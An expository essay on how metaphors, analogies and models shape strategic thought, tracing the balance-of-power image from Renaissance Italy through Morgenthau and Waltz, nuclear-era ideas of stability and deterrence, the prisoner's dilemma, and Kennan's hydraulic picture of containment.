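# Metaphors and models in nuclear-era strategic thought, from the balance of power to deterrence and stability

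## What metaphors, models and analogies do in strategy

Strategic thought deals with how states use or threaten force against rivals who are making their own plans. Much of its vocabulary comes from other subjects. European diplomats spoke of a balance of power, as though power had weight. American officials after 1945 spoke of containing the Soviet Union, as though it were a fluid under pressure, and writers on nuclear weapons have spoken of arms races and stable deterrence. People also reason with these comparisons, and the comparison they choose affects what they think they need to find out.

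Suppose that two hostile states have 100 nuclear bombers each, all kept on ten airfields whose locations the other knows. A diplomat who pictures the rivalry as a pair of scales asks which side is heavier and is reassured to find them balanced. A nuclear planner who pictures it as a system, stable or unstable, asks what happens after a shock, such as a false radar warning. The planner has reason for alarm because a few dozen bombers could destroy all 100 of the enemy's on the ground, so a government that believes the warning has a motive to attack at once. Now suppose that one state has 300 missiles and the other 100, all in submarines that neither navy can find. The balance is now three to one, yet the planner worries less, because neither government could disarm the other and both can wait to find out whether the warning was real.

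The balance of power, with its image of a pair of scales, has been central to the theory and practice of international relations for about five hundred years, according to Little (2007) in *The Balance of Power in International Relations*. Nuclear strategists began to talk about stability only in the 1950s, influenced most by the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958).

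### Metaphor, analogy and model

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, as when a commentator says that a new alliance has tipped the balance against France. Some metaphors are ornamental, such as "a pillar of respectability", which a writer can replace with a literal phrase and lose nothing. Others change how people understand the subject. Little takes this distinction from the philosopher Max Black, who wrote that a metaphor of the second kind "selects, emphasizes, suppresses, and organizes" features of the thing it describes.

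An analogy is an argument that because two cases are alike in some respects, what held in one will hold in the other. In *Analogical Reasoning*, Gentner and Smith (2012) call the familiar case the base and the case under study the target. A candidate inference is a fact that someone posits about the target by completing the pattern found in the base. Their example likens an electric circuit to a plumbing system; a student who knows that a narrow pipe lets less water through may infer that something in the circuit restricts the current. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that the conclusions of such arguments generally do not follow with certainty, and that the support for them varies in strength. A general who argues that bombing will break this enemy because it broke the last one is making a candidate inference, and still has to show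 that the two enemies are alike in the respects that made bombing work.

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished positive, negative and neutral analogies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates them with the old picture of a gas as a crowd of billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of properties that gas molecules and billiard balls share, such as mass. The negative analogy consists of properties they don't share, such as colour, which only the balls have. The neutral analogy consists of properties that nobody has yet sorted into either group. Research focuses on these properties, because each one suggests a question about the gas.

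A model is a simplified account, verbal or mathematical, with stated assumptions from which predictions follow. The scales become a model when someone assigns quantities and rules to their parts. Suppose states A, B, C and D have 40, 30, 35 and 30 army divisions. The first rule is that an alliance's weight is its members' total number of divisions. The second is that states left outside an alliance heavier than any of them will ally with each other. If A and B form an alliance of 70 divisions, the model predicts that C and D will ally, shrinking the gap between the two heaviest sides from 35 divisions to 5. If C joins A and B instead, the prediction has failed. The metaphor alone could not have failed in this way, because a commentator could have described either outcome as a movement of the scales.

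Writing the rules down also shows what the model leaves out. It treats all divisions as equally good and assumes that allies come when called. Scientists routinely simplify in this way, as when physicists ignore friction or economists assume that buyers are perfectly informed. Simplifying becomes a problem when a conclusion depends on it. A frictionless model is nearly right for a skater on ice but wrong for a car on a road. Models of nuclear strategy commonly replace a government with one calm decision-maker who knows the facts, so somebody has to check separately whether their conclusions still hold once confusion, faulty radar and quarrelling ministries are taken into account.

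### Little's framework: metaphor, myth and model

Little treats the balance of power as a metaphor, a myth and a model. As a metaphor, it changes what "power" means. In everyday use, power belongs to somebody who gets somebody else to do something. The image of scales draws attention to the whole distribution of power, because the effect of a weight depends on what is in the other pan, and adding weight to one side moves the other. Little describes this as a move from an agency-based concept of power to a structural one. In his example, relations between the United States and Vietnam in the late 1960s look quite different once China is put in the pan with Vietnam.

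"Myth" has two senses in the book. For scholars who model their work on the natural sciences, a myth is a mistake, specifically the one described by the political scientist Martin Landau, whom Little quotes as saying that "to take a metaphor literally is to create a myth". In the other sense, a myth is a story, accurate or not, through which people understand their political world and argue about how to order it. One such story is that the balance of power preserved Europe as a system of independent states.

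A real pair of scales with unequal weights stays down on the heavier side, because nothing moves weight across to the lighter pan. On Little's account, the metaphor alone suggests constant movement with no settled outcome, and the idea that the scales tend towards rest comes from the myth. The second rule in the four-state model above, that outsiders will combine, therefore cannot be derived from the behaviour of scales and needs evidence about how governments behave.

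*Reconceiving the balance of power* (2010), a review essay on Little's book, objects that he does not explore the relation between the balance of power as a myth and as a reality. The objection is fair, because a story can serve the people who tell it and still be true. Showing that the balance of power works as a myth does not establish whether coalitions did form against the strongest state.

### Equilibrium and stability

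A system is in equilibrium when nothing inside it is causing it to change. A pencil standing exactly on its point is in equilibrium, and so is a marble at the bottom of a bowl. A small knock topples the pencil, and gravity pulls it over harder the further it leans. If the marble is knocked, it rolls up the side, comes back and settles where it was. An equilibrium is stable when the system tends to return to it after a disturbance, as the marble does.

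Stability also depends on the size of the disturbance. A hard enough blow sends the marble over the rim of the dish, so a claim that something is stable is incomplete until it specifies the disturbance. The claim must also identify a restoring force. Gravity and the curve of the dish return the marble to the bottom whatever anyone thinks about them. Between states, only decisions could act as a restoring force, and the people making them may misread the disturbance. Calling something "stable" or an "equilibrium" doesn't imply approval, since a bad situation can also be a stable equilibrium.

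The two bomber forces in the opening example resemble the pencil. Neither government has a pressing reason to act on a quiet day, but a small alarm can give both a reason. The submarine forces are more like the marble. Specialists still disagree about which disturbances and outcomes "strategic stability" should cover.

### First strike, second strike and deterrence

A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. A second-strike force consists of the weapons that would survive such an attack and could retaliate. The same missile may serve for either purpose, and whether it counts towards a second-strike force depends on how well its owner has hidden, moved or protected it. Owning nuclear weapons is therefore no guarantee of being able to answer an attack. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter pressed this point in RAND's *The Delicate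 Balance of Terror*, a 1958 paper that questioned whether deterrence follows automatically once both sides can deliver nuclear weapons. (RAND is a research organisation that grew up advising the US Air Force.)

Deterrence means preventing an action by making its expected cost exceed its expected gain, where "expected" means weighted by likelihood. If an attacker would gain G, and retaliation costing C would follow with probability p, deterrence holds when

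p × C > G.

If an aggressor stands to gain 10 but would lose 1,000 to retaliation, any chance of retaliation above one in a hundred is enough to deter it. By this arithmetic, even a doubtful threat deters if the retaliation would be terrible enough.

The formula assumes, however, that a government which holds back gets peace. In a crisis its leaders may think that the enemy is about to attack, and then they compare striking first with being struck. Suppose an enemy attack would destroy 50 of their cities, but a first strike would leave the enemy only enough bombers to destroy 2. If q is the probability that the attack is coming, the expected loss from waiting is 50q cities, so striking first looks like the smaller loss once q passes 4 per cent. If the enemy's missiles are in submarines, a first strike spares no cities. Striking first then means losing 50 cities, so waiting is better unless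 the attack is certain. Neither government in this example wants a war, but the vulnerability of the bombers is enough to make starting one attractive.

*The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a text hosted by the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, turns this reasoning into an index. Let D1 be the damage that the United States could do to the Soviet Union by striking first, and D2 the damage it could do by striking second; d1 and d2 are the corresponding figures for Soviet attacks on the United States. The difference D1 − D2 is what the Soviet Union stands to lose by waiting, d1 − d2 is what the United States stands to lose, and

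instability = (D1 − D2) × (d1 − d2).

With the figures above, the bombers score 48 × 48 = 2,304 and the submarines score zero, although the two sides' forces were equal on the airfields and unequal at sea. The index also rates the early American nuclear monopoly as stable, although one side had all the nuclear weapons.

Because of the multiplication, the index gives zero whenever one side has nothing to gain by going first. This is the Soviet Union's position under what the text labels "U.S. Superiority", so the index is zero even though an American first strike would cut the damage to the United States from large to small. That makes sense if the danger is mutual fear, with each side attacking because it expects the other to. But the index misses the danger of a government that attacks from calculation, with no fear of being attacked.

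### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, gave strategists a second way to model rivalry. In its best-known example, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and invites each to confess. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Many writers have applied this structure to two states that must each decide, without a binding agreement, whether to build a new weapon. In the table, 4 is the best result and 1 the worst, and state A's result comes first in each pair.

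| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by building. A should therefore build whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both build and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Both building is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which no player can gain by changing course alone. It is an equilibrium of the drain-pipe kind, which persists even though both states would prefer a different outcome.

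Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at RAND, devised the game and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they wanted to know whether players would learn to reach the equilibrium, and the two colleagues did not settle into constant defection (always confessing, or always building). John Nash, for whom the equilibrium is named, replied that this did not show defection to be irrational in a game played once. He added that when play may go on indefinitely, other strategies can be in equilibrium, including cooperating until the other player defects and then never cooperating again. States that share a border or an ocean meet repeatedly, so the single-round table is a doubtful guide to them.

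The order of the payoffs deserves as much suspicion. If we exchange the 3s and the 4s, each state would rather see both hold back than be the only one to build. Holding back is now the best reply to a rival who holds back, and building is still the best reply to a rival who builds, so the game has two equilibria, one good and one bad. In this version, inspectors who can prove that the other side is holding back solve the problem. In the original they don't help, because a state that knows its rival is holding back gains by building. Two analysts can agree on every weapon count and still recommend opposite policies because they put different preferences in the table, and the table offers no evidence about which preferences a government has.

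### Three tests

Metaphors, models and analogies should be judged first by what they help people notice. Little retells a case from the organisational theorist Donald Schön, in which researchers were trying to improve a paintbrush with synthetic bristles. When they thought of the paintbrush as a pump, they noticed that paint flows through the channels between the bristles, and that the synthetic bristles bent so sharply that they closed these channels. Similarly, picturing a system under shock led nuclear planners to pay attention to where bombers were based.

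The second test is what the comparison hides, the subject of Hesse's negative analogy. The image of a balance hides the fact that governments, unlike weights in a pan, watch each other and change their minds. People who think in terms of stability can also describe a confrontation in full without mentioning what the two sides are quarrelling about or which of them benefits from the existing arrangement.

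Finally, we can ask what observation would count against a model. Outsiders joining the heavier alliance would count against the four-state model. The claim that deterrence between two nuclear powers is stable is much harder to test, because years without nuclear war would fit equally well if neither side ever meant to attack or if both were lucky. Better evidence would have to come from what leaders believed about the other side's intentions in moments of alarm, and how near they came to acting on those beliefs.

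## The balance of power as a pair of scales

European rulers were asking whether power was balanced long before the nuclear era. The idea comes from fifteenth-century Italy. According to Little, the historian M. S. Anderson finds the first clear reference in 1439, when Francesco Barbaro suggested that Venice was trying to establish a balance of power among the Italian states. Another historian, Jonathan Haslam, doubts that the idea goes back so far.

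### From Italy to Utrecht

The best-known early account is in *History of Italy and History of Florence* (1964 in English translation), by Guicciardini, a Florentine diplomat of the early sixteenth century. Around 1490 the main powers in Italy were Venice, Milan, Florence, Naples and the Papacy, which ruled its own territory. Venice was stronger than any one of its rivals but much weaker than all of them together. Lorenzo de' Medici, who ran Florence without a prince's title, thought that growth in any of the larger states would endanger the city, so he worked to keep Italian affairs in balance. In 1480 Naples, Milan and Florence had renewed an alliance for twenty-five years, mainly to stop Venice from expanding. The allies distrusted one another, but Guicciardini thought this did not weaken the peace, because each watched for sparks and hurried to put them out.

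The rulers had private reasons for wanting peace. Ferdinand of Naples may have feared that a quarrel would let the French in. Lodovico Sforza had taken control of Milan from his young nephew and found it easier to keep in peacetime. Lorenzo died in April 1492, and his son Piero came to a secret understanding with Naples. Sforza concluded that Naples could now attack him with Florentine help, so he turned to the Pope, the Venetians and finally foreign armies. A French army entered Italy in 1494.

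Guicciardini never specified what kind of balance he had in mind. Little points out that Italians of the time also used *bilancio* for double-entry book-keeping, and that musicians had a similar idea in counterpoint. Geffray Fenton chose scales when he translated the history into English in 1579. In his dedication, he told Elizabeth I that God had put "the balance of power and justice" in her hands, to weigh the actions of the other Christian kings. The pairing is odd, because scales stand for justice by giving the same reading whoever is buying or selling, while a queen who holds the balance of power has her own interests and can add her weight to either pan.

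The negotiators who ended the Thirty Years' War often invoked the balance of power, but the Peace of Westphalia (1648) does not mention it, as *The Balance of Power from the Thirty Years' War* explains. The balance of power entered treaty law at Utrecht in 1713. Charles II of Spain had died childless in 1700 and left his whole empire to Philip of Anjou, a grandson of Louis XIV of France. Britain, the Dutch Republic and the Austrian Habsburgs fought for more than a decade, largely to prevent one king from ruling both France and Spain. The British treaty with France, in the translation given in Heraldica's *The Treaties of Utrecht (1713)*, declares that the security and liberties of Europe "could by no means bear the Union" of the two kingdoms. Article 2 of the British treaty with Spain went further and made preserving the balance of power a condition of peace in Europe. Philip kept Spain and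 its colonies but gave up his claim to the French throne.

Lawyers disagree about how much this changed, according to *The peace of Utrecht and the balance of power* (Oxford University Press, 2014). Some hold that Utrecht made the balance a founding principle of the law of nations. Others reply that later eighteenth-century treaties rarely mention it, and then nearly always in connection with a royal succession. Even that narrow use was a large step, because European rulers held much of their land by inheritance, and the powers at Utrecht overrode the rules of inheritance to keep one king from becoming too strong.

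The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in his 1752 essay *Of the Balance of Power* that the idea was ancient and only the phrase was modern. The Athenians, he wrote, "always threw themselves into the lighter scale". They backed Thebes against Sparta until Thebes won the battle of Leuctra, and then went over to Sparta. Hume considered balancing common sense, but he recognised that rulers could ignore it and often did. His counterexample was Rome, which subdued its neighbours one after another without ever facing a general coalition, often with the help of kings it would later dominate. The only ruler he credited with understanding the danger was Hiero of Syracuse, an ally of Rome who sent help to Carthage so that Rome would not be left without a rival.

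Hume also thought that Britain took balancing too far. The terms Britain accepted from France in 1697 had been on offer in 1692, and the terms it accepted in 1748 had been on offer in 1743. He blamed British "imprudent vehemence" for more than half of the wars with France and for the whole public debt. Britain's allies counted its forces as their own and so refused reasonable offers of peace. A state that always joins the same side loses the freedom of choice that makes it useful as a balancer.

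### The model inside the metaphor

American statesmen long regarded all this as a European vice. In the 1840s President Polk declared that the balance of power could have no application in North America, and Woodrow Wilson later called it a discredited game. Hans Morgenthau, a German émigré scholar, set out to change their minds in *Politics Among Nations* (1948), which became a standard textbook. Morgenthau argued that wherever several independent states compete for power, a balance will emerge, along with policies for preserving it. Governments can divide the heavier side, compensate one another with territory, or add to the lighter side by arming and making alliances. In Morgenthau's account, Britain had for centuries been the "holder" of the balance, committed to neither side and ready to join whichever was losing.

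This account contains a model that treats power as a single measurable quantity, so that a fleet and an army go on the same scale. Arming adds weight to a pan, and an alliance moves weight into it. Allies' strengths add up, as in the four-state model. The holder of the balance stands aside, compares the pans and steps into the lighter one.

Guicciardini's Italy can serve as an example, with invented strengths: Venice 40, Milan 30, Naples 30, Florence 20 and the Papacy 20.

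| Alignment | Venice's side | Opposing side |
|---|---|---|
| Naples, Milan and Florence against Venice | 40 | 80 |
| Milan goes over to Venice | 70 | 50 |
| The Papacy then joins Naples and Florence | 70 | 70 |
| The Papacy joins Venice and Milan instead | 90 | 50 |

When Milan changes sides, Venice goes from 40 points behind to 20 ahead. Milan's strength is only 30, but the gap moves by 60 because its weight moves from one pan to the other. To get the same shift by arming, Venice would have had to add 60 to its own 40. This is why balance-of-power diplomats were so preoccupied with alliances: winning over a rival's ally is quicker than building an army and shifts the balance by twice the ally's strength. The Papacy, one of the two weakest states on the list, then determines whether the balance is even or heavily one-sided. The last row is roughly the alignment that Sforza arranged.

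Balancing in this way depends on knowing the weights. Suppose that every estimate of an alliance's strength may be wrong by a fifth in either direction. With Milan on Venice's side, the Papacy might estimate their combined strength at 56 when it is really 70, and the opposing side's at 60 when it is really 50. It would then join Venice and Milan, believing they were weaker, and create the 90 to 50 imbalance it was trying to avoid.

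Even a perfect balance gives little comfort under these conditions. At 70 to 70, a cautious government estimates its own strength at 56 and the enemy's at 84. To be sure of not being weaker, it would need a true strength of 105, since four-fifths of 105 is 84. Equally cautious opponents would then need nearly 158. Each side wants only safety, but the model, which was supposed to settle at equality, never settles. Morgenthau counted this difficulty among the chief weaknesses of the balance of power. Morgenthau's list of the elements of a nation's strength includes its national character, its morale and the quality of its diplomacy, which nobody can measure. Governments therefore aim for a margin of safety, which in practice means superiority.

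Allies add another kind of error. If there is an even chance that Milan will stay out of a war, Venice can calculate an average strength of 55 for its side, but its actual strength will be either 40 or 70.

### One phrase, many meanings

In the first row of the table, the league is twice as strong as Venice, yet Guicciardini praised this arrangement as an even balance. He meant that nobody could dominate Italy, which can be true even when the pans hold very unequal weights.

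Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, reviewed the literature in 1953 and found eight meanings of "balance of power". Writers had used it for any distribution of power, for equilibrium, for hegemony (domination by one state), for stability and peace, for instability and war, for power politics in general, for a universal law of history, and for a system that guides policy-makers. Several of these contradict each other. Haas also distinguished between using the phrase to describe, to recommend, to explain and to make propaganda. In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) find all four uses in one sentence of the US National Security Strategy of 2002, which promised "a balance of power that favors human freedom". The sentence describes American predominance, recommends that it continue, associates it with a moral good and assumes that predominance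 is the way to spread freedom.

The British scholar Martin Wight drew up a list of nine in 1966:

- an even distribution of power
- the principle that power ought to be evenly spread
- the existing distribution, whatever it happens to be
- the principle that great powers should make equal gains at the expense of weak ones
- the principle that our own side needs a margin of strength, to guard against an uneven distribution
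- a special role in keeping the distribution even, when a state is said to "hold" the balance
- a special advantage in the existing distribution, also expressed by "holding" the balance
- predominance
- a built-in tendency of international politics to produce an even distribution

Equal gains are the least familiar item on Wight's list. When Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland in the late eighteenth century, they could say that they had kept the balance because each took a share. The list also shows how a minister can start by asking for equality, then ask for a margin, and end by defending predominance, while still calling it the "balance of power". Some of this is propaganda, but the arithmetic above shows that an honest minister could shift in the same way, since a government unsure of the weights needs a large margin before it can be confident of equality.

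Little distinguishes adversarial from associational balances more clearly than either list does. In an adversarial balance, two sides face each other and each tries not to be outweighed, as the scales suggest. In an associational balance, the powers agree on a distribution that protects them all. Writers who described this second kind preferred other images. In the sixteenth century, the jurist Alberico Gentili compared Europe to an arch that falls without its keystone, and Archbishop Fénelon later used the same image to argue that neighbours must unite against any state that threatens to dominate. Emer de Vattel and Prince Metternich described Europe as a body. At the peace conferences from Utrecht onwards, the phrase "just equilibrium" expressed the same associational idea.

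The scales and the arch lead to different advice. If a rival suffers a famine or a revolt, a government that thinks of the balance as a pair of scales sees a gain, because the other pan is lighter. If it thinks of an arch instead, it sees cause for alarm, because one of the stones holding up its own is loose.

A. F. Pollard, an Oxford historian, complained in the early 1920s that the meaning of "balance of power" had changed during the nineteenth century without diplomats noticing. For Lord Castlereagh, Britain's foreign secretary at the end of the Napoleonic Wars, it had meant co-operation to keep Europe stable. By 1914 it meant two hostile alliances. Paul Schroeder, a later historian, describes an earlier change in the opposite direction, from a competitive balance in the eighteenth century to a more co-operative equilibrium after Napoleon's defeat. The two accounts cover different periods,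 so both can be true. Writers of the 1950s had the adversarial sense in mind when they spoke of a "balance of terror".

### Waltz's market

By 1948 there was no longer a holder of the scales. Morgenthau recognised that the United States and the Soviet Union so far outweighed every other state that Britain could no longer decide the outcome by changing sides. If a balance of power required a balancer, there should have been no balance during the Cold War.

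In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz compared the balance of power to a market rather than a pair of scales. Firms in a competitive market try to make a profit. None of them intends to bring prices down, but they undercut one another, so prices fall towards costs, and firms that fail to adapt go out of business. Waltz argued that states are in a similar position. No government stands above them to protect them, so at a minimum they try to survive. When one state becomes threateningly strong, others build up their own forces, which Waltz called internal balancing, or form alliances, which he called external balancing. States also copy the methods of the most successful. As a result, balances of power form whether or not any statesman aims at one.

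Waltz accused Morgenthau of having turned "a possible effect into a necessary cause", that is, of treating the balance as a rule that statesmen follow when it is only a possible result of their efforts. Little considers this unfair to Morgenthau, whose argument was more complex. Waltz's version, however, demands less of governments, since it requires neither skilled diplomats nor a disinterested Britain. It also made the Cold War look safer than Morgenthau had thought, because two superpowers depend mainly on their own armaments, and a government can judge its own arms production better than it can judge whether an ally will come to its aid.

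The analogy is weakest where Waltz needs it most. Firms in an unregulated market do not always keep competing. They merge, buy up their rivals or drive them out, and sometimes one firm is left with the whole trade, which is why governments have laws against monopoly. Among states, the equivalent of monopoly is hegemony, and no higher authority exists to forbid it. Someone reasoning from markets to states could therefore just as well predict that one state will absorb the others. Waltz's candidate inference needs support from history because economics cannot provide it.

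### Is an even balance peaceful?

A. F. K. Organski's *World Politics* (1958) attacked a different part of the tradition, the assumption of many advocates of the balance that equality keeps the peace because neither side can be confident of winning. According to his power transition theory, peace is more likely when one state is far stronger than the rest, because the weak dare not attack it and it has no need to attack them. War becomes likely when a challenger that dislikes the existing order draws level with the leading state. The usual example is Germany's rise against Britain before 1914. Organski also thought the important changes in strength come from inside countries, above all from industrialisation, so moving allies between the pans can do little to offset them.

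Organski and Jacek Kugler later tested the idea on great-power wars since the mid-nineteenth century in *The War Ledger* (1980). The major wars came when one contender was overtaking another, although about half of the overtakings passed without war. There were very few such wars, so the result is weak evidence by itself.

Whether equal power leads to war may depend on whether the division of benefits has kept up with the division of power. Suppose that two states share territory worth 100, and that each would lose 20 by fighting a war over all of it, win or lose. The weaker state has a 20 per cent chance of winning and holds 20 of the territory. It could expect 20 − 20 = 0 from fighting, so it is better off keeping what it has. If its industry then grows until its chance of winning is 50 per cent, but it still holds only 20, it could expect 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, which is more than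 it holds. If the leading state had meanwhile conceded territory until each held 50, fighting would still be worth 30 and neither would want it. Power is equal in both cases, but the rising state gains from war only when its share of the territory has lagged behind its power, a condition that Organski's theory expresses with the word "dissatisfied".

Balance theorists can reply that Organski is answering a different question. Kaufman and colleagues make this point about later versions of his theory, which compare states in pairs and try to explain peace. The theory they associate with Waltz looks at the whole system and tries to explain why no single state takes it over. War may be what prevents a takeover, as it was in the decade of fighting before Utrecht, so a war between equals is not evidence against this theory. The reply is a good one, but anyone who uses it has to give up the claim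 that a balance of power keeps the peace, which was the policy's main appeal to most of its supporters.

### Do states balance?

Waltz wrote that hegemony has led to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Nearly all the evidence for this came from modern Europe, where the theory originated. Kaufman and colleagues therefore assembled eight studies of other systems and found that hegemony was repeatedly the outcome. These systems included the Middle East under Assyria, Greece and Persia, ancient India, the Warring States of China, the Mediterranean during the rise of Rome, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

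The contributors count a system as mainly hierarchical when one state dominates most of it, and they define hegemony as effective control over another state's foreign policy. This definition doesn't require conquest, so it includes cases such as China's lordship over Korea and Vietnam under the Ming dynasty. A stricter definition would arguably produce fewer hegemonies, but it would still include Rome and the Qin conquest of China. The contributors also looked for failed attempts at balancing, so as not to count every hegemony as proof that nobody had resisted.

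The Italian figures show one reason why resistance fails. Any two of Milan, Naples and Florence can outweigh Venice's 40, since the weakest pair has 50. Each of the three would therefore like to stay at home and let the other two pay for the war, which political scientists call buck-passing. If all three do so, Venice meets no opposition. States may also join the stronger side (bandwagoning), hoping to share the winnings or be treated more mildly. A clever conqueror encourages both by offering separate deals. It is also often unclear who the main threat is, and states that combine to bring down one hegemon may clear the way for the next.

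The other half of Waltz's mechanism, copying a rival's successful methods, meets resistance at home because reforms that strengthen a state usually take something away from powerful people. Meanwhile, a state that has learned to tax and recruit in the lands it conquers grows stronger with every victory, so delay makes it harder for others to balance against it.

Europe looks different partly because new powers kept arriving from its edges. Russia and later the United States intervened when a state at the centre threatened to dominate, like new weights added to a pair of scales. Most scholars accept that the European outcome was roughly balanced, Kaufman and colleagues note, but they question whether deliberate or automatic balancing produced it. The political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson, who examined Europe from 1495 to 1999, found that great powers tended to ally against a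 very strong land power, but did so much less regularly against one that was merely the strongest.

Eight cases are more than enough to refute a claim about all centuries, but they are a poor guide to how often balancing works now, because all of them come from before modern industry or from outside the system that produced it. The years after the Cold War seemed to offer a new test, since the United States was by far the strongest state and no military alliance formed against it. Waltz called the situation unnatural and expected it to pass. Other scholars proposed that rivals were "soft balancing", or obstructing American policy by milder methods. Critics answered that this was ordinary diplomatic friction under a new name. They had a strong point, because if every diplomatic quarrel counts as balancing, it is hard to imagine any behaviour that would count against the theory.

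## Soviet power as fluid pressure: containment, 1946 to 1954

Early in the Cold War, American officials worried a great deal about Greece, Iran and Czechoslovakia, though none of them was powerful. A diplomat who simply compared American and Soviet strength would have been fairly reassured. *NSC 68*, a secret American policy report of 1950, estimated that the United States had nearly four times the output of the Soviet Union in 1949 and made nearly four times as much steel. The Soviet Union had the larger army, but the United States had the world's only atomic bombs until August 1949. The officials' worry is easier to understand if we picture Soviet power as a liquid, which can escape through a small hole as well as a large one.

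### Kennan's stream

In February 1946 George Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent Washington an analysis of Soviet policy that became known as the Long Telegram. He wrote that Soviet power did not respond to reason but was "highly sensitive to logic of force", and usually withdrew when it met strong resistance. The Foreign Service Journal (2004) recounts that he returned to the subject in January 1947 in a paper for James Forrestal, the secretary of the navy. The paper appeared in *Foreign Affairs* that July, signed only "X". Reporters soon identified Kennan, who by then ran the State Department's planning staff, so readers took the article for official policy.

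Kennan (1947), in *The Sources of Soviet Conduct*, described Soviet political action as "a fluid stream which moves constantly, wherever it is permitted to move". The stream fills every corner it can reach in the "basin of world power". When it meets a barrier it cannot pass, it changes course, but the pressure continues. Kennan traced this patience to the Marxist doctrine that capitalism was bound to fall, which meant that Soviet leaders had no timetable and could retreat without panic. This made them easier than Hitler to turn back at any one place, but less likely to give up after a single defeat.

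Kennan proposed containment, the application of counter-force "at a series of constantly shifting geographical and political points". He asked readers to suppose that the West kept this up for ten to fifteen years. In that time, he thought, exhaustion, uneven industrial development and a struggle to succeed Stalin might weaken the Soviet Union from within, and Soviet power would either break up or gradually mellow. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, after about three times as long as he had supposed.

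A few paragraphs before the stream metaphor, Kennan had compared the Soviet government to a clockwork toy car that runs in one direction until something stops it. The two images call for different defences, because one solid obstacle in a known place can stop a toy car, while water can flow around an obstacle, so somebody has to watch the whole bank.

### How the hydraulic model works

In Kennan's account, the pressure comes from inside the Soviet system. Soviet leaders need a foreign enemy to justify dictatorship at home, so no concession from abroad can reduce their hostility. The Soviet Union advances wherever resistance is weakest. If it is blocked there, the pressure remains as strong as before and it tries somewhere else. A place where nobody is strong enough to resist is a "power vacuum", which the Soviet Union will fill unless someone else does so first.

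Scales compare only the total on each side, whereas a dam fails at its weakest point. Suppose a defender has forces of 120, an attacker has 60, and the attacker could break through at any of six places along the frontier between them. Suppose also that the defender holds any place where its forces at least match the attacker's.

| How the defender thinks about the problem | Forces it needs |
|---|---|
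| Compare the totals | 60 |
| Move one force to whichever place the attacker threatens | 60, if it arrives in time |
| Hold all six places in advance | 6 × 60 = 360 |

With 120, the defender has twice what it needs for either of the less demanding policies and a third of what it needs for the last. Kennan's article can support both of the last two. His reference to "constantly shifting" points suggests a mobile force that follows the threat, but towards the end he called for "unalterable counter-force at every point" where the Russians showed signs of encroaching. A government that can detect those signs early may need only 60, but one that expects to be surprised needs 360.

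Comparing Soviet power to water makes the defender's task look harder than it is, because water presses on every part of a dam at once, while a division sent to Iran is not available in Germany. A fixed quantity of water also gets shallower as it spreads. If 60 units of water stand six deep in a basin with an area of ten, and a wall gives way so that the area grows to fifteen, the depth falls to four and the pressure on the remaining walls falls too. Kennan had argued along these lines in May 1945, when he wrote that further Soviet advances would only add to "responsibilities already beyond the Russian capacity to meet". A Soviet advance in one place raises the danger elsewhere only if the conquered territory adds to Soviet strength, as the factories of western Germany might have done and the mountains of northern Greece would not.

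Iran was the first test of the claim about barriers, and the outcome seemed to support it, though not conclusively. Soviet troops stayed there after 2 March 1946, the date by which the wartime allies had agreed to leave. The United States protested and announced that it was sending the battleship *Missouri* to the eastern Mediterranean, and on 25 March Kennan reported that Moscow had agreed to withdraw within six weeks. But before its troops left, Moscow also secured Iran's consent to a joint oil company, a deal that the Iranian parliament did not reject until October 1947. The Soviet government may have yielded to the threat of force, or it may have withdrawn because it thought it had gained the oil deal in return.

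The metaphor of a vacuum is more misleading than that of a stream, because it leaves out the people and groups already in a place. In October 1946 Kennan wanted the United States to work with Britain to prevent "new power vacuums" in the Near and Middle East. The following February Britain announced that it could no longer afford to support Greece and Turkey, and in March President Truman asked Congress to take over that support. His speech, known as the Truman Doctrine, promised support to "free peoples" resisting armed minorities or outside pressure, without naming any limit. Greece already had a government, an army and a communist insurgency, each with its own aims.

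Local people can also change the communism that reaches them. Yugoslavia's communists came to power largely through their own efforts and broke with Moscow in 1948. In early 1947, Kennan had already told audiences that communist parties, such as those of China, France and Brazil, might become more independent once they governed. The hydraulic model cannot represent a communist state that resists the Soviet Union, because a liquid has the same properties wherever it flows.

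### Lippmann's objection and Kennan's reply

Walter Lippmann, an influential newspaper columnist, attacked the article in a series published in September and October 1947. He predicted that containment would commit the United States to indefinite military holding actions all around the edge of the Soviet world and surrender the "strategic initiative" to Moscow. In the six-place example, the attacker chooses where to send its 60, while the defender needs 360 to cover all six places. Lippmann also thought the policy misused American power, which lay in industry, ships and aircraft rather than in large armies. He expected Washington to end up supporting weak governments along the perimeter and being drawn into their quarrels. He preferred to negotiate the withdrawal of the Soviet and Western armies from the middle of Europe, because he saw the Red Army's presence there as the main danger.

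Kennan drafted a reply to Lippmann in April 1948 but never sent it. "The Russians don't want to invade anyone," he wrote. They preferred to work through local communists, and the way to beat them was to restore healthy political life in the countries concerned. He called defending every such country by military means an absurdity, much as Lippmann had. In his memoirs, published in 1967, Kennan wrote that he had meant "the political containment of a political threat", and conceded that the article's language had been careless. He also recalled thinking that only five regions could produce modern military strength on a large scale: the United States, Britain, the Rhine valley, the Soviet Union and Japan. Moscow held one of them, and containment had to keep it from getting the others. This reasoning is close to the balance-of-power metaphor of scales, in which a place matters for the weight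 it would add to one side.

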